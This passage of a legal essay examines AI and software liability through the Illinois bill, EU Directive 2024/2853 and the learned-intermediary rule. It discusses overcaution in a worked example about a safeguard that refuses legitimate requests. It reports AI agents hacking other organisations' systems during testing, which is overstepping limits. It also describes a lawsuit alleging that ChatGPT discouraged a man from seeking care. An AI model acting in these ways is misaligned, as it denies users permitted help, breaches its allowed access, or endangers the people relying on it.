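In 2026 Illinois legislators considered a bill that would have made part of this view law. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) as Senate Bill 3444 on February 4. It applied to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. The developer of such a model would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, the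 developer would generally have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model.

A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, brought about in one of two ways. In the first, the model caused or materially enabled the harm through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This largely fits the view that the user is responsible, because someone usually has to choose to make or use such a weapon. In the second, the model itself did something that would be a crime if a person did it, "with no meaningful human intervention". None of the four arguments supports a shield there, since no user chose the harm. The bill would also have protected careless developers, as long as they were not reckless. A developer that deployed its own model had to describe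 how it would monitor for critical harm, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers cannot see what their users do.

OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that a company's state of mind does not usually matter to liability for highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators elsewhere on bills to increase developers' liability, said the bill would give developers near-total protection in exchange for meeting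 a very weak requirement.

OpenAI changed its position in May. The company's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to a report reprinted in Isabel Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had supported the bill for other reasons, chiefly to align state and national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement. In April, though, the company's spokesperson had praised the bill's approach without mentioning any reservations.

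The official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows no floor vote on the bill, which the Senate sent back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, the last of several extended deadlines. Illinois instead passed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers.

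### The five pump cases

The Illinois bill would not have applied to a case involving one patient and one hospital pump, but the view behind it implies who is responsible in all five cases.

In case A, where the compiler mistranslates correct code, the pump maker is the compiler's user, so a strict supporter of this view would hold the pump maker responsible. The arguments for doing so are poor, because the compiler was defective, nobody misused it, and its maker could have found the error without knowing anything about hospitals. A more moderate supporter would make an exception for tools that don't work as intended.

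The view works well in case B, where the programmer made the mistake and the pump maker answers for its own program. Under this view, the pump maker also answers in case C, where an AI model wrote the faulty code and the programmer accepted it. That is fair if the programmer had the time and skill to review the code. It is less fair if a competent reviewer would probably have missed the fault, and if the AI developer knew that its model tended to produce such faults and did not disclose this.

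This view gives its harshest result in Case D. The nurse, or the hospital that employs her, would be responsible for an overdose she never intended, because she chose to ask a chatbot and enter what it told her. The argument about missing context is little help to the developer if she asked a complete question and the answer was wrong. The developer also could have discovered that its model made errors about doses without watching any users.

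In case E the attacker acted freely and knew what the chatbot's help was for, so this view holds the attacker wholly responsible. That is most convincing if the attacker asked one ordinary question about how pumps work. If the attacker had spent weeks asking, from the same account, how to give a patient a fatal overdose without setting off the alarm, the developer would look more like the shopkeeper who heard the plan and sold the knife anyway. Even then, the strict version of the view would let the patient's family claim only against the attacker.

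## The view that the developer is responsible

Few attackers can pay for the harm they cause, so a claim against one is often worthless. Supporters of developer responsibility look instead at who could have made the harm less likely. The developer decides how to train and test a model, can change it for every user at once, and has records that victims never see.

One version of this view treats the developer as a manufacturer, which is liable if its product is defective. The other treats it as a professional, like a doctor or an architect, who is liable if the work falls below the standard of competent colleagues. If a competent team releases a model that turns out to be dangerous, the developer may have to pay under the first version but probably not under the second.

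### The cheapest cost avoider

The manufacturer version owes most to Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Courts should therefore place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Kaner reasoned the same way about software publishers. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff made the test easier to apply. A judge would decide only which party was best placed to compare the costs and act on the answer, without having to work out whether a particular precaution was worth taking. That party would pay for the accidents and choose its own precautions.

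Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, applies this framework to AI. She expects product liability to give developers a reason to design more safely, and she expects lawsuits to uncover risk information that regulators do not yet have.

When the harm starts with an error in the model, the developer is usually a strong candidate for liability. It can correct a recurring dosing mistake in a chatbot once, while thousands of hospitals would each have to check the doses themselves. It can also spread the cost of injuries across all its customers through its prices. It holds the training records, test results and logs, so it is best able to find out what went wrong.

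However, Calabresi's test does not always place liability on the developer. If a pharmacist can check a dose in ten seconds against a chart the hospital already owns, the hospital may be the cheapest cost avoider. Spreading the cost is also harder for software than for lathes. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, points out that a bug exists in every copy of a program, so it can hurt every customer at once. Insurers can manage unrelated injuries that occur steadily over time much more easily than a single failure that affects everyone.

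Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses the same economic approach and concludes that AI mostly resembles traditional products. He thinks the main difficulties arise with very complex systems and with systems whose benefits go largely to people other than the developer. A diagnostic model may save many lives while its developer earns only a modest fee. If the developer had to pay for every mistake, it might withdraw the model even though it did far more good than harm.

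Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help victims considerably, because they would not need to propose an alternative design. The proposal seems right if someone mislabelled the data, since the model then departs from what its developer intended. It is harder to defend if the developer got the data it chose but chose poorly, because that looks more like a design decision.

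To win an ordinary American product claim, the victim would have to show that the model is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. American courts disagree on whether a model is a product. In most states, a victim who claims that the model's design was defective would also have to show that there was a reasonable alternative design, usually one worth its cost.

### A worked example

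Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot whose wrong answers cause ten serious harms a year, each costing $5 million. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would prevent 60 per cent of those harms. These figures are invented.

| Yearly cost | No safeguard | Safeguard | Safeguard that also refuses good requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious harms | $50 million (10 harms) | $20 million (4 harms) | $20 million (4 harms) |
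| The safeguard | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Value lost through wrong refusals | $0 | $0 | $20 million |
| Total | $50 million | $40 million | $60 million |

The safeguard costs $20 million and prevents $30 million of harm, so leaving it out looks like a design defect. But if it also blocks legitimate requests, and users lose $20 million of value as a result, its total cost is $40 million, which is more than the harm it prevents. The developer can then argue that leaving it out was reasonable.

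Whether the safeguard is worthwhile depends on how much wrong refusals cost users, which is very hard to measure. It stops being worthwhile once that cost exceeds $10 million, which is only a dollar per user per year. A developer can estimate how often its model wrongly refuses, but the value of an answer that nobody received is largely guesswork. The value of preventing an injury is also open to dispute. At $7 million per harm, the six prevented harms would be worth $42 million, and the safeguard would be worthwhile again even with the refusals.

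The evidence is so uncertain that the burden of proof could decide the case. *Barker* puts that burden on the manufacturer, so a California jury that couldn't settle on a figure should find for the victim. A jury with the same doubt should find for the developer in a state where the plaintiff bears the burden.

Each victim must also show that the safeguard would have prevented their own injury. If it prevents 60 per cent of harms, it probably would have prevented any given one, so ten victims might all win even though it would have helped only six. If it prevents 40 per cent, all ten might lose. Courts often distrust purely statistical proof, so a victim would do better to test the original question on a version of the model with the safeguard.

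Calabresi's approach, fully applied, would keep these calculations out of court. The developer would pay for all ten harms whether or not the design was defective, and would decide privately whether to buy the safeguard. It would still leave out the safeguard that refused good requests, assuming cancelled subscriptions made it bear its users' losses. But the ten victims would receive $50 million instead of nothing, at a cost of $5 per user per year. American product liability does not go that far, because it requires a defect.

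### The developer as a professional

Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, is the leading advocate of treating software developers as professionals. He argues that because nobody can write software without errors, an error is no more proof of bad work than a patient's death is proof of bad medicine. Under malpractice law, a doctor must use the skill and knowledge that members of the profession normally have, and courts generally defer to accepted practice.

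Choi is more cautious about extending this standard to AI. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), he argued that deferring to custom makes sense when society depends on a service and its experts cannot agree on one right way to provide it. He did not think society depended on AI in this way yet, so he favoured strict liability for the time being. A professional standard might come later, for the parts of AI development on which experts still disagreed. His reason for waiting weakens as hospitals and other businesses come to depend on AI models.

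In a note in the *New York University Law Review*, Musser borrows a different part of malpractice law, its limits on who can sue. Musser compares two disasters that each caused about $10 billion in losses. In 2017 Russian-backed hackers spread the NotPetya malware through a small Ukrainian company's accounting software, and the company could hardly have stopped them. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed computers around the world, with no hacker involved. Most American reform proposals would make developers liable only for flaws that attackers exploit. The Ukrainian company could therefore be liable, but CrowdStrike would not be, and neither would the developer of a chatbot that gives an honest nurse the wrong dose.

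Musser would instead make developers liable for careless work of any kind, but only to their customers and a few people close to the contract. Under the Restatement's rule on financial loss, a third party can sue a professional only if three conditions hold:

- the professional had a financial interest in the work
- the third party belonged to a limited group that the work was meant to benefit
- the third party lost money by relying on the work in a transaction that the professional intended to influence

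This limit would protect people who give software away, since they have no customers. It would also leave some victims without compensation, which Musser accepts is true of any rule meant to save developers from ruin. The argument mainly concerns financial loss. People already have a general duty to take care not to injure others physically, so the limit need not stop the patient in the pump cases from suing.

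Customers would gain the most if developers owed a professional's duty of care. Clients usually cannot judge a professional's work, so the law imposes this duty regardless of the contract, and the Restatement treats disclaimers of it as suspect. Under such a rule, Mortenson might have recovered more than its licence fee from Timberline.

A victim suing under the professional version would have to prove what competent developers normally do, that this developer fell short of it, and that the shortfall caused the injury. In the worked example, the main question would be whether competent developers install safeguards of that kind, and the totals in the table would matter less.

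This standard is weak because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owners liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. In malpractice cases, courts largely give up the power to find a customary practice careless. Giving it up would be harmful in AI cases, because a few companies set the custom and employ many of the experts who could testify about it.

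### What Directive 2024/2853 covers

The European Union has written the manufacturer version into law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces a directive from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier ones. A chatbot released in 2025 could probably still come under the new rules if its developer later modified it substantially, because the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) treat a substantially modified product as essentially new.

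Article 4 lists software as a product. Under the recitals, this applies whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and providers of AI systems are manufacturers. A European victim therefore does not have to argue that software is a product. But the recitals exclude information, including e-books and "the mere source code of software", so a listing of a compiler's code is not a product even though the running compiler is.

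The exclusion of information could complicate chatbot cases. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the 1985 directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI developer could argue that a wrong dose is also just bad advice. The patient would reply that a newspaper prints words someone has written, while a chatbot generates its answer by running software, and that this software failed. The patient has the better argument, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new rules.

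Under Article 2, the Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This would protect most volunteers who contribute to GCC. However, a company can supply a free product commercially, and a supplier that takes users' personal data in exchange may also lose the exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that publishes a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. That would depend on whether a court saw the release as commercial and whether the licence actually let people use, change and share the software freely.

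If a pump maker builds exempt software into its pump, the pump maker alone is liable for the defect. If the software came from a commercial supplier, Article 8 makes both companies liable, provided the defective software made the pump defective. Article 12 lets the patient collect the full sum from either company. The supplier has a defence under Article 11 if the fault lay in the pump's design or the pump maker's instructions. The pump maker can also agree not to seek repayment from a small software company, but the agreement cannot affect the patient's claim.

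### Defects and control after sale

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard is closer to California's consumer-expectations test than to the risk-utility test, although judges may consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would therefore not settle whether the chatbot is defective.

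Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. Article 11 removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that is still within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, though the Directive does not itself oblige anyone to supply them. A developer that hosts its own model can change it at any time, so it will rarely be able to show that a defect arose after the model left its control. The maker of a compiler that a customer installed ten versions ago and never updated is better placed to use the defence.

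Another defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Countries may depart from it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and that Germany will mostly keep it. The defence would help an AI developer against a claim about a kind of failure that researchers had never seen, but not against a claim about wrong doses, a danger that any developer can test for.

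### Evidence, other people's acts and damages

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes each step easier. Once the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence under Article 9, though courts can protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, courts must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

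The most important presumption for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The victim then need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. According to the recitals, the victim does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its features make the link hard to prove. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

Businesses worry about how judges will interpret the rule. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden drafted the threshold in less demanding terms than "excessive difficulties". Countries generally cannot make the rules stricter or looser, so courts may have to decide whether those drafts comply.

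Under Article 13, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, the third party's part does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, but the victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate it. Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can cap or exclude liability to the victim.

The Directive covers a much narrower range of losses. Under Article 6, people can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Damage to property used only for work is excluded. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, and financial loss alone, discrimination and invasion of privacy are not grounds for liability. Mortenson would therefore have had no claim for its $1.95 million. In most cases the right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market.

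### National laws and the quarrel over AI liability

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. By early December at least four of the 27 had done so. Reed Smith reported in August that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The new German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The Netherlands and Slovakia had bills before parliament in August and may have passed them since.

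Other countries will be late. As of 4 December, Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill, according to Januschewsky. Sweden's proposed law would not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). In August, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a victim in a late country would generally have to rely on the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

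In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. It could have covered losses that Directive 2024/2853 does not cover, including discrimination and harm to businesses.

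Members of the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger and asked for a liability law that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

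Kokalari's answer does not address compensation. The AI Act lets regulators demand information from developers and fine them, but fines do not compensate victims. The dispute followed incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, described lawmakers' concern that such experiments leave the public and European businesses not fully protected (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). That concern is well founded for businesses, because Directive 2024/2853 compensates only people. It is weaker for someone physically injured by a commercial chatbot, who already has most of what the withdrawn proposal offered.

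### The AI LEAD Act and California's AB 316

A bill in the US Congress takes a similar approach to Europe's. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings, among other grounds. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use contract terms to take away users' rights under the act.

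The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. At the end of September 2026, senators from both parties were still pressing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

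California has already passed a much smaller measure, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Illinois bill would instead have shielded developers from some claims of this kind.

AB 316 does not create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable. The victim still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other basis for liability. The developer can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was partly at fault. A chatbot developer could not defend itself by saying that the model produced that dose autonomously, but it could argue that the nurse should have checked the dose.

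### Who pays in the pump cases

The manufacturer version works best in case A, where the compiler mistranslated correct code. The compiler did not do what its maker intended, and the patient does not have to show that anyone was careless. In Europe the patient could sue the pump maker and would also have a good claim against a commercial compiler maker. The compiler maker might argue that its program was never a component of the pump, since only the program's output went into the pump. The patient could answer that the compiler was itself a defective product. Under the professional version, the patient would have to show that the compiler's developers tested it less thoroughly than competent developers would have. An obscure bug in a well-tested compiler would probably not be enough.

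Neither version gives the patient much of a claim against the compiler maker in case B, because the compiler accurately translated the programmer's mistake. The pump maker is the manufacturer, and its programmer is the professional whose work was inadequate.

In case C, where an AI model wrote the faulty code, the developer could use the European exclusion for source code to argue that it supplied only text, which the pump maker turned into a working program. The patient would have to present the model as the defective product and the bad code as evidence of the defect. The professional version raises more practical questions, such as whether the developer had tested the model on safety-critical code and told customers how often it failed.

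The European rules help the patient most in case D. The nurse is a third party, so her failure to check the dose would not reduce the developer's liability if the chatbot was defective. The developer would have to disclose its test results, and the patient could ask the court to presume a defect if one was still too hard to prove. One wrong answer might not show a defect, but a pattern of wrong doses probably would. An American patient relying on the professional version would need an expert to testify that competent developers test for such errors or stop their models from giving doses at all.

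The attacker in case E is also a third party, and the recitals to the Directive mention criminals who exploit a security flaw. But the patient would first have to show that the chatbot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The developer could point to another recital, which describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". An attempt to poison a patient may be predictable, but it is not lawful. Under the professional version, the patient's family would need to show that competent developers would have made the model refuse those requests, and that the refusal would have stopped the attack.

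## The view that the expert between tool and victim is responsible

There is often an expert between a general-purpose tool and the person it harms, such as a doctor who reads a model's recommendation, a nurse who sets a pump or an engineer who reviews code. A third view is that this expert should be responsible for the harm, because the expert's job includes judging whether the tool's output suits the case. American courts have reasoned this way about warnings for prescription drugs since the 1960s. AI developers that sell to professionals would benefit from the same treatment, and a bill in Congress would protect them considerably more.

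### The learned-intermediary rule

Makers ordinarily have to warn the people who use their products. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, under the learned-intermediary rule, they warn the doctor instead. A maker that adequately warns the doctor has met its duty to warn, and the doctor must then tell the patient what they need to know. The term "learned intermediary" seems to date from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a federal appeals decision of 1966. Reed Smith, a law firm that openly favours the rule, finds precedent for it in all fifty states.

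The Supreme Court of New Jersey, in *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (1999), traced the rule to four assumptions: courts did not want to come between doctors and patients, patients largely left decisions to their doctors, drug makers had no good way of reaching patients, and the risks were too complicated to explain to them. Washington's highest court gave another reason in 2022, in a passage Reed Smith reprints: a maker cannot tailor a warning to a patient whose medical history it does not know.

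Section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998) bases the duty to warn on who can reduce the danger. A drug or device is defective if its maker fails to give reasonable warnings to health-care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm". The maker must warn the patient directly when it knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be in that position.

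If the maker warns the doctor properly and the doctor says nothing to the patient, the patient has a claim against the doctor but not the maker. If the maker's warning was inadequate, the patient can sue the maker but must prove that a better warning would have made a difference. The Supreme Court of California considered what the patient must prove in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024). Michelle Himes had received electroconvulsive therapy 26 times and said that it left her with permanent brain damage and memory loss. Her doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known of those risks. The court held that she could still win by showing that he would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment against his advice.

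The rule covers only claims about warnings. Section 6(c) of the Restatement has a separate design-defect test for drugs and devices that patients can legally get only by prescription. The test is hard for patients to meet, because a design is defective only if reasonable providers who knew the risks and benefits would not prescribe the product to any class of patients. Most AI models don't require a prescription, so a patient who challenged a chatbot's design would normally use the ordinary tests, and a perfect warning to the doctor would not end the case.

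### Vaccination clinics and magazine advertisements

The rule makes little sense when no doctor assesses the patient. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a federal appeals court held that the maker of a polio vaccine had to warn patients itself, because people at mass immunisation clinics received it without a doctor considering each case. Mondaq's *What The Rule Is And How It Applies* describes *Mazur v. Merck*, in which another appeals court held that a nurse supervising vaccinations at a school did not qualify as a substitute for a doctor, because she lacked a doctor's training and could not make the individual medical judgement the rule assumes. The court noted that nurses had qualified elsewhere in limited circumstances.

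In *Perez*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey made an exception for advertising. The case concerned Norplant, a contraceptive in six capsules that a doctor placed under the skin of a woman's arm. According to the plaintiffs, Wyeth promoted it from 1991 on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*, praising its convenience and leaving out the pain and scarring that removal could cause. The court held, by five votes to two, that a company that markets a prescription drug directly to patients owes them a proper warning. If the warning complies with federal drug regulations, courts presume that it is adequate. The majority also held that a doctor's involvement does not necessarily prevent the advertising from being a legal cause of the injury, so a jury may divide responsibility between the maker and the doctor.

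The dissenters thought New Jersey's legislature had already settled the matter in the makers' favour. Earlier in 1999 a federal appeals court had applied the ordinary rule to Norplant under Texas law, so the exception was disputed from the start. The reasoning is still useful for AI because it bases the maker's duty on the audience the maker chose to address.

### Users and buyers who already know

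Outside medicine, suppliers have two related defences. The first protects a supplier from liability to a trained user injured by a danger familiar to the trade. William Keith Johnson was an air-conditioning technician with the highest federal certification in his field. He said that heating pipes containing leftover refrigerant had exposed him to phosgene, a poisonous gas, and damaged his lungs. Manufacturers and technicians had generally known of the danger since 1931. Johnson had received safety sheets with the refrigerant and sometimes read them, but he testified that he had not understood he should avoid heating it.

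Johnson's own lack of knowledge did not help him, because in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008) the Supreme Court of California asked what members of his trade generally knew or should have known. A supplier therefore does not have to test each customer's understanding.

The other defence concerns a knowledgeable buyer that passes a danger on to people unaware of it. Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. Traces of it ended up in cement pipe. William Webb handled that pipe without any warning as a warehouseman and driver in the 1970s, and learned in 2011 that he had a fatal cancer. The jury put 49 per cent of the fault on Johns-Manville and 18 per cent on Special Electric. The trial judge still ruled for Special Electric, because Johns-Manville did not need a warning about asbestos.

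In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), the Supreme Court of California held that a buyer's expertise alone does not excuse the supplier, because it protects users only if the buyer is likely to use it for their benefit. The supplier must show that it relied on the buyer to warn users and that its reliance was reasonable, given how serious the danger was, how likely the buyer was to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned users directly.

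| Rule | Injured person | What has to be proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned intermediary | A doctor's patient | The patient must prove that the warning to the doctor was inadequate and that this caused the injury |
| Sophisticated user | The trained user | The supplier must prove that the trade generally knew, or should have known, of the danger |
| Sophisticated intermediary | Someone further down the chain | The supplier must prove that it warned the buyer, or that the buyer knew or should have known of the specific danger, and that it reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others |

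A chatbot developer would find the last of these difficult. If it hosts its own model, it can often put a warning on the user's screen, whereas an asbestos broker could not label another company's pipe.

### Software behind the doctor

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI can influence a prescription. In one, the software gives information to the doctor, for example by flagging drug interactions in a hospital's records system. The doctor decides what reaches the patient, and the learned-intermediary rule may still protect the developer from a claim that it failed to warn the patient.

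The developer would have to give an adequate warning to get that protection. Such a warning would let the doctor know which recommendations to check, for example by stating that the model often misses dose reductions for patients with poor kidney function. A notice that the model "can make mistakes" is too vague for that. If the doctor received only the vague notice, the patient could try to show that a properly warned doctor would have checked the dose. This would be easier than the route Himes took, because the patient would not have to prove what she herself would have decided.

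Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, argues that the rule does not fit generative models at all. The rule assumes that the doctor is better placed than the maker to judge how a known risk applies to the patient. When a model invents convincing evidence, Xu thinks the developer is better placed, because it can study that kind of failure and a busy doctor can hardly detect it. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, since the explanation is another output that may be wrong.

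Xu's argument is a good objection to treating the doctor's signature as settling liability, but a weaker objection to the rule itself. The rule already protects the developer only if the warning was adequate, and it requires that the patient be warned directly if doctors cannot reduce the risk. A court could accept everything Xu says about invented evidence and reach Xu's result by applying section 6(d). The issue would take a different form in Europe, which, as Xu notes, has no exact equivalent of the rule.

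### Can the expert check the tool?

The view depends on the expert being able to catch the tool's mistakes. Xu describes an invented but realistic case. An 82-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat weighs 58 kilograms and has a creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, of 1.7. A hospital's model recommends 5 milligrams of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day and cites guideline language that does not exist. The prescribing information halves that dose for anyone who meets two of three criteria, and he meets all three: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kilograms or less, and creatinine of 1.5 or more. His doctor, short of time, approves the higher dose, and the patient has a severe bleed.

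Xu uses the case to show how fluent text can make a doctor less wary, but the case is also evidence for the other side. The dosing criteria are short, public and printed in the prescribing information. A doctor who ignored the model's citation and looked there would have found the error within a minute or two, so holding the doctor responsible seems reasonable. It would be much less reasonable if the model had misread a subtle pattern in a scan or left one allergy out of a summary of 400 pages of records, because the doctor could catch the mistake only by doing the whole job again.

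Even when a check is easy, people tend to stop making it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations, particularly under time pressure, and researchers have documented it in aviation, nuclear plants and hospitals, according to Xu. It has an awkward consequence for tools that improve. Suppose a model makes 10,000 dosing recommendations a year and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Doctors who catch 70 of those 100 errors let 30 through. A better version makes only 50 errors, but its doctors have grown used to its being right and catch just 20. Thirty errors still reach patients. (The figures are invented, and a real hospital might do better or worse.)

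Those 30 patients may have no negligence claim against the expert whom this view holds responsible. If most careful doctors would have missed the error, the doctor who missed it was probably not negligent.

Xu would divide liability according to how much real human review a system receives. Where a doctor must approve each output, the doctor would remain primarily liable, but the developer would share liability if the model produced a dangerous falsehood, supported it with fabricated evidence, and left the doctor no practical chance of checking. The developer would be strictly liable for systems that receive no meaningful review. Xu imagines a clinic whose staff accept 99 per cent of a chatbot's "low-risk" ratings, and would consider treating that system as autonomous even though a human nominally reviews the ratings. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position from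 medical ethics in *Beyond Automation*, arguing that oversight requires competence and independence as well as a person in the loop.

An acceptance rate is ambiguous evidence, though, because doctors would also accept 99 per cent of the outputs of a model that was right 99 per cent of the time. A court would learn more from how often they accepted wrong outputs, which a hospital could measure by inserting known errors into practice cases.

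### A chatbot that advises the patient

In Etkin and Joralemon's other scenario, a chatbot gives prescribing advice straight to the patient, with no doctor in between, so the reason for protecting the maker disappears. The patient is a poor substitute for a doctor in judging that advice. In one survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5 per cent had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it. In an experiment, lay readers could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers and trusted both about equally.

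Better models solve only part of this problem. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that its GPT-5.5 Instant had cut factual problems in health answers by 71 per cent. The law firm also describes a randomised Oxford Internet Institute study with more than 1,200 participants. Chatbots identified the condition 94 per cent of the time when researchers gave them the full clinical details. People who used chatbots for the same kind of case chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than with a web search, largely because they left out symptoms and the chatbots did not ask about them. A doctor would normally have asked, so a patient could argue that the failure to ask follow-up questions is a design defect, which no warning to anyone would cure.

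*Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in July 2026, may test such arguments. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, alleges that from June 2024 ChatGPT-4o diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nervous system, and drew up a recovery plan. He says it repeatedly told him his dizziness, unstable blood pressure and groin tenderness were not serious. On 13 July 2025 he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the lung's arteries by blood clots. According to the complaint, his doctors attributed it to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice. His eight claims include defective design, failure to warn and the unauthorised practice of medicine. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

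OpenAI could not easily use the learned-intermediary rule against Winters, because his complaint is that no doctor was involved. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a statement by some of his lawyers, also alleges that the chatbot coached him against going to hospital and that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as a source of medical information. If Winters can prove that OpenAI promoted it that way, he could borrow from *Perez* the principle that a company that addresses patients directly must warn them directly.

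The company has better defences. Jamie Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, thinks causation may be the best one for developers of AI health tools, who can point to a user's existing illness, other sources of information and failure to see a doctor. Disclaimers are less reliable. Winters alleges that the chatbot's safety warnings became weaker as the conversations went on, and Lanphear expects plaintiffs to argue that a product built to interpret symptoms encourages the reliance that its terms forbid. Some of these products also accept uploaded medical records, so they could tailor warnings to the user's history. This removes one of the old reasons for sending warnings through doctors, which is that a drug's maker doesn't know the patient's history.

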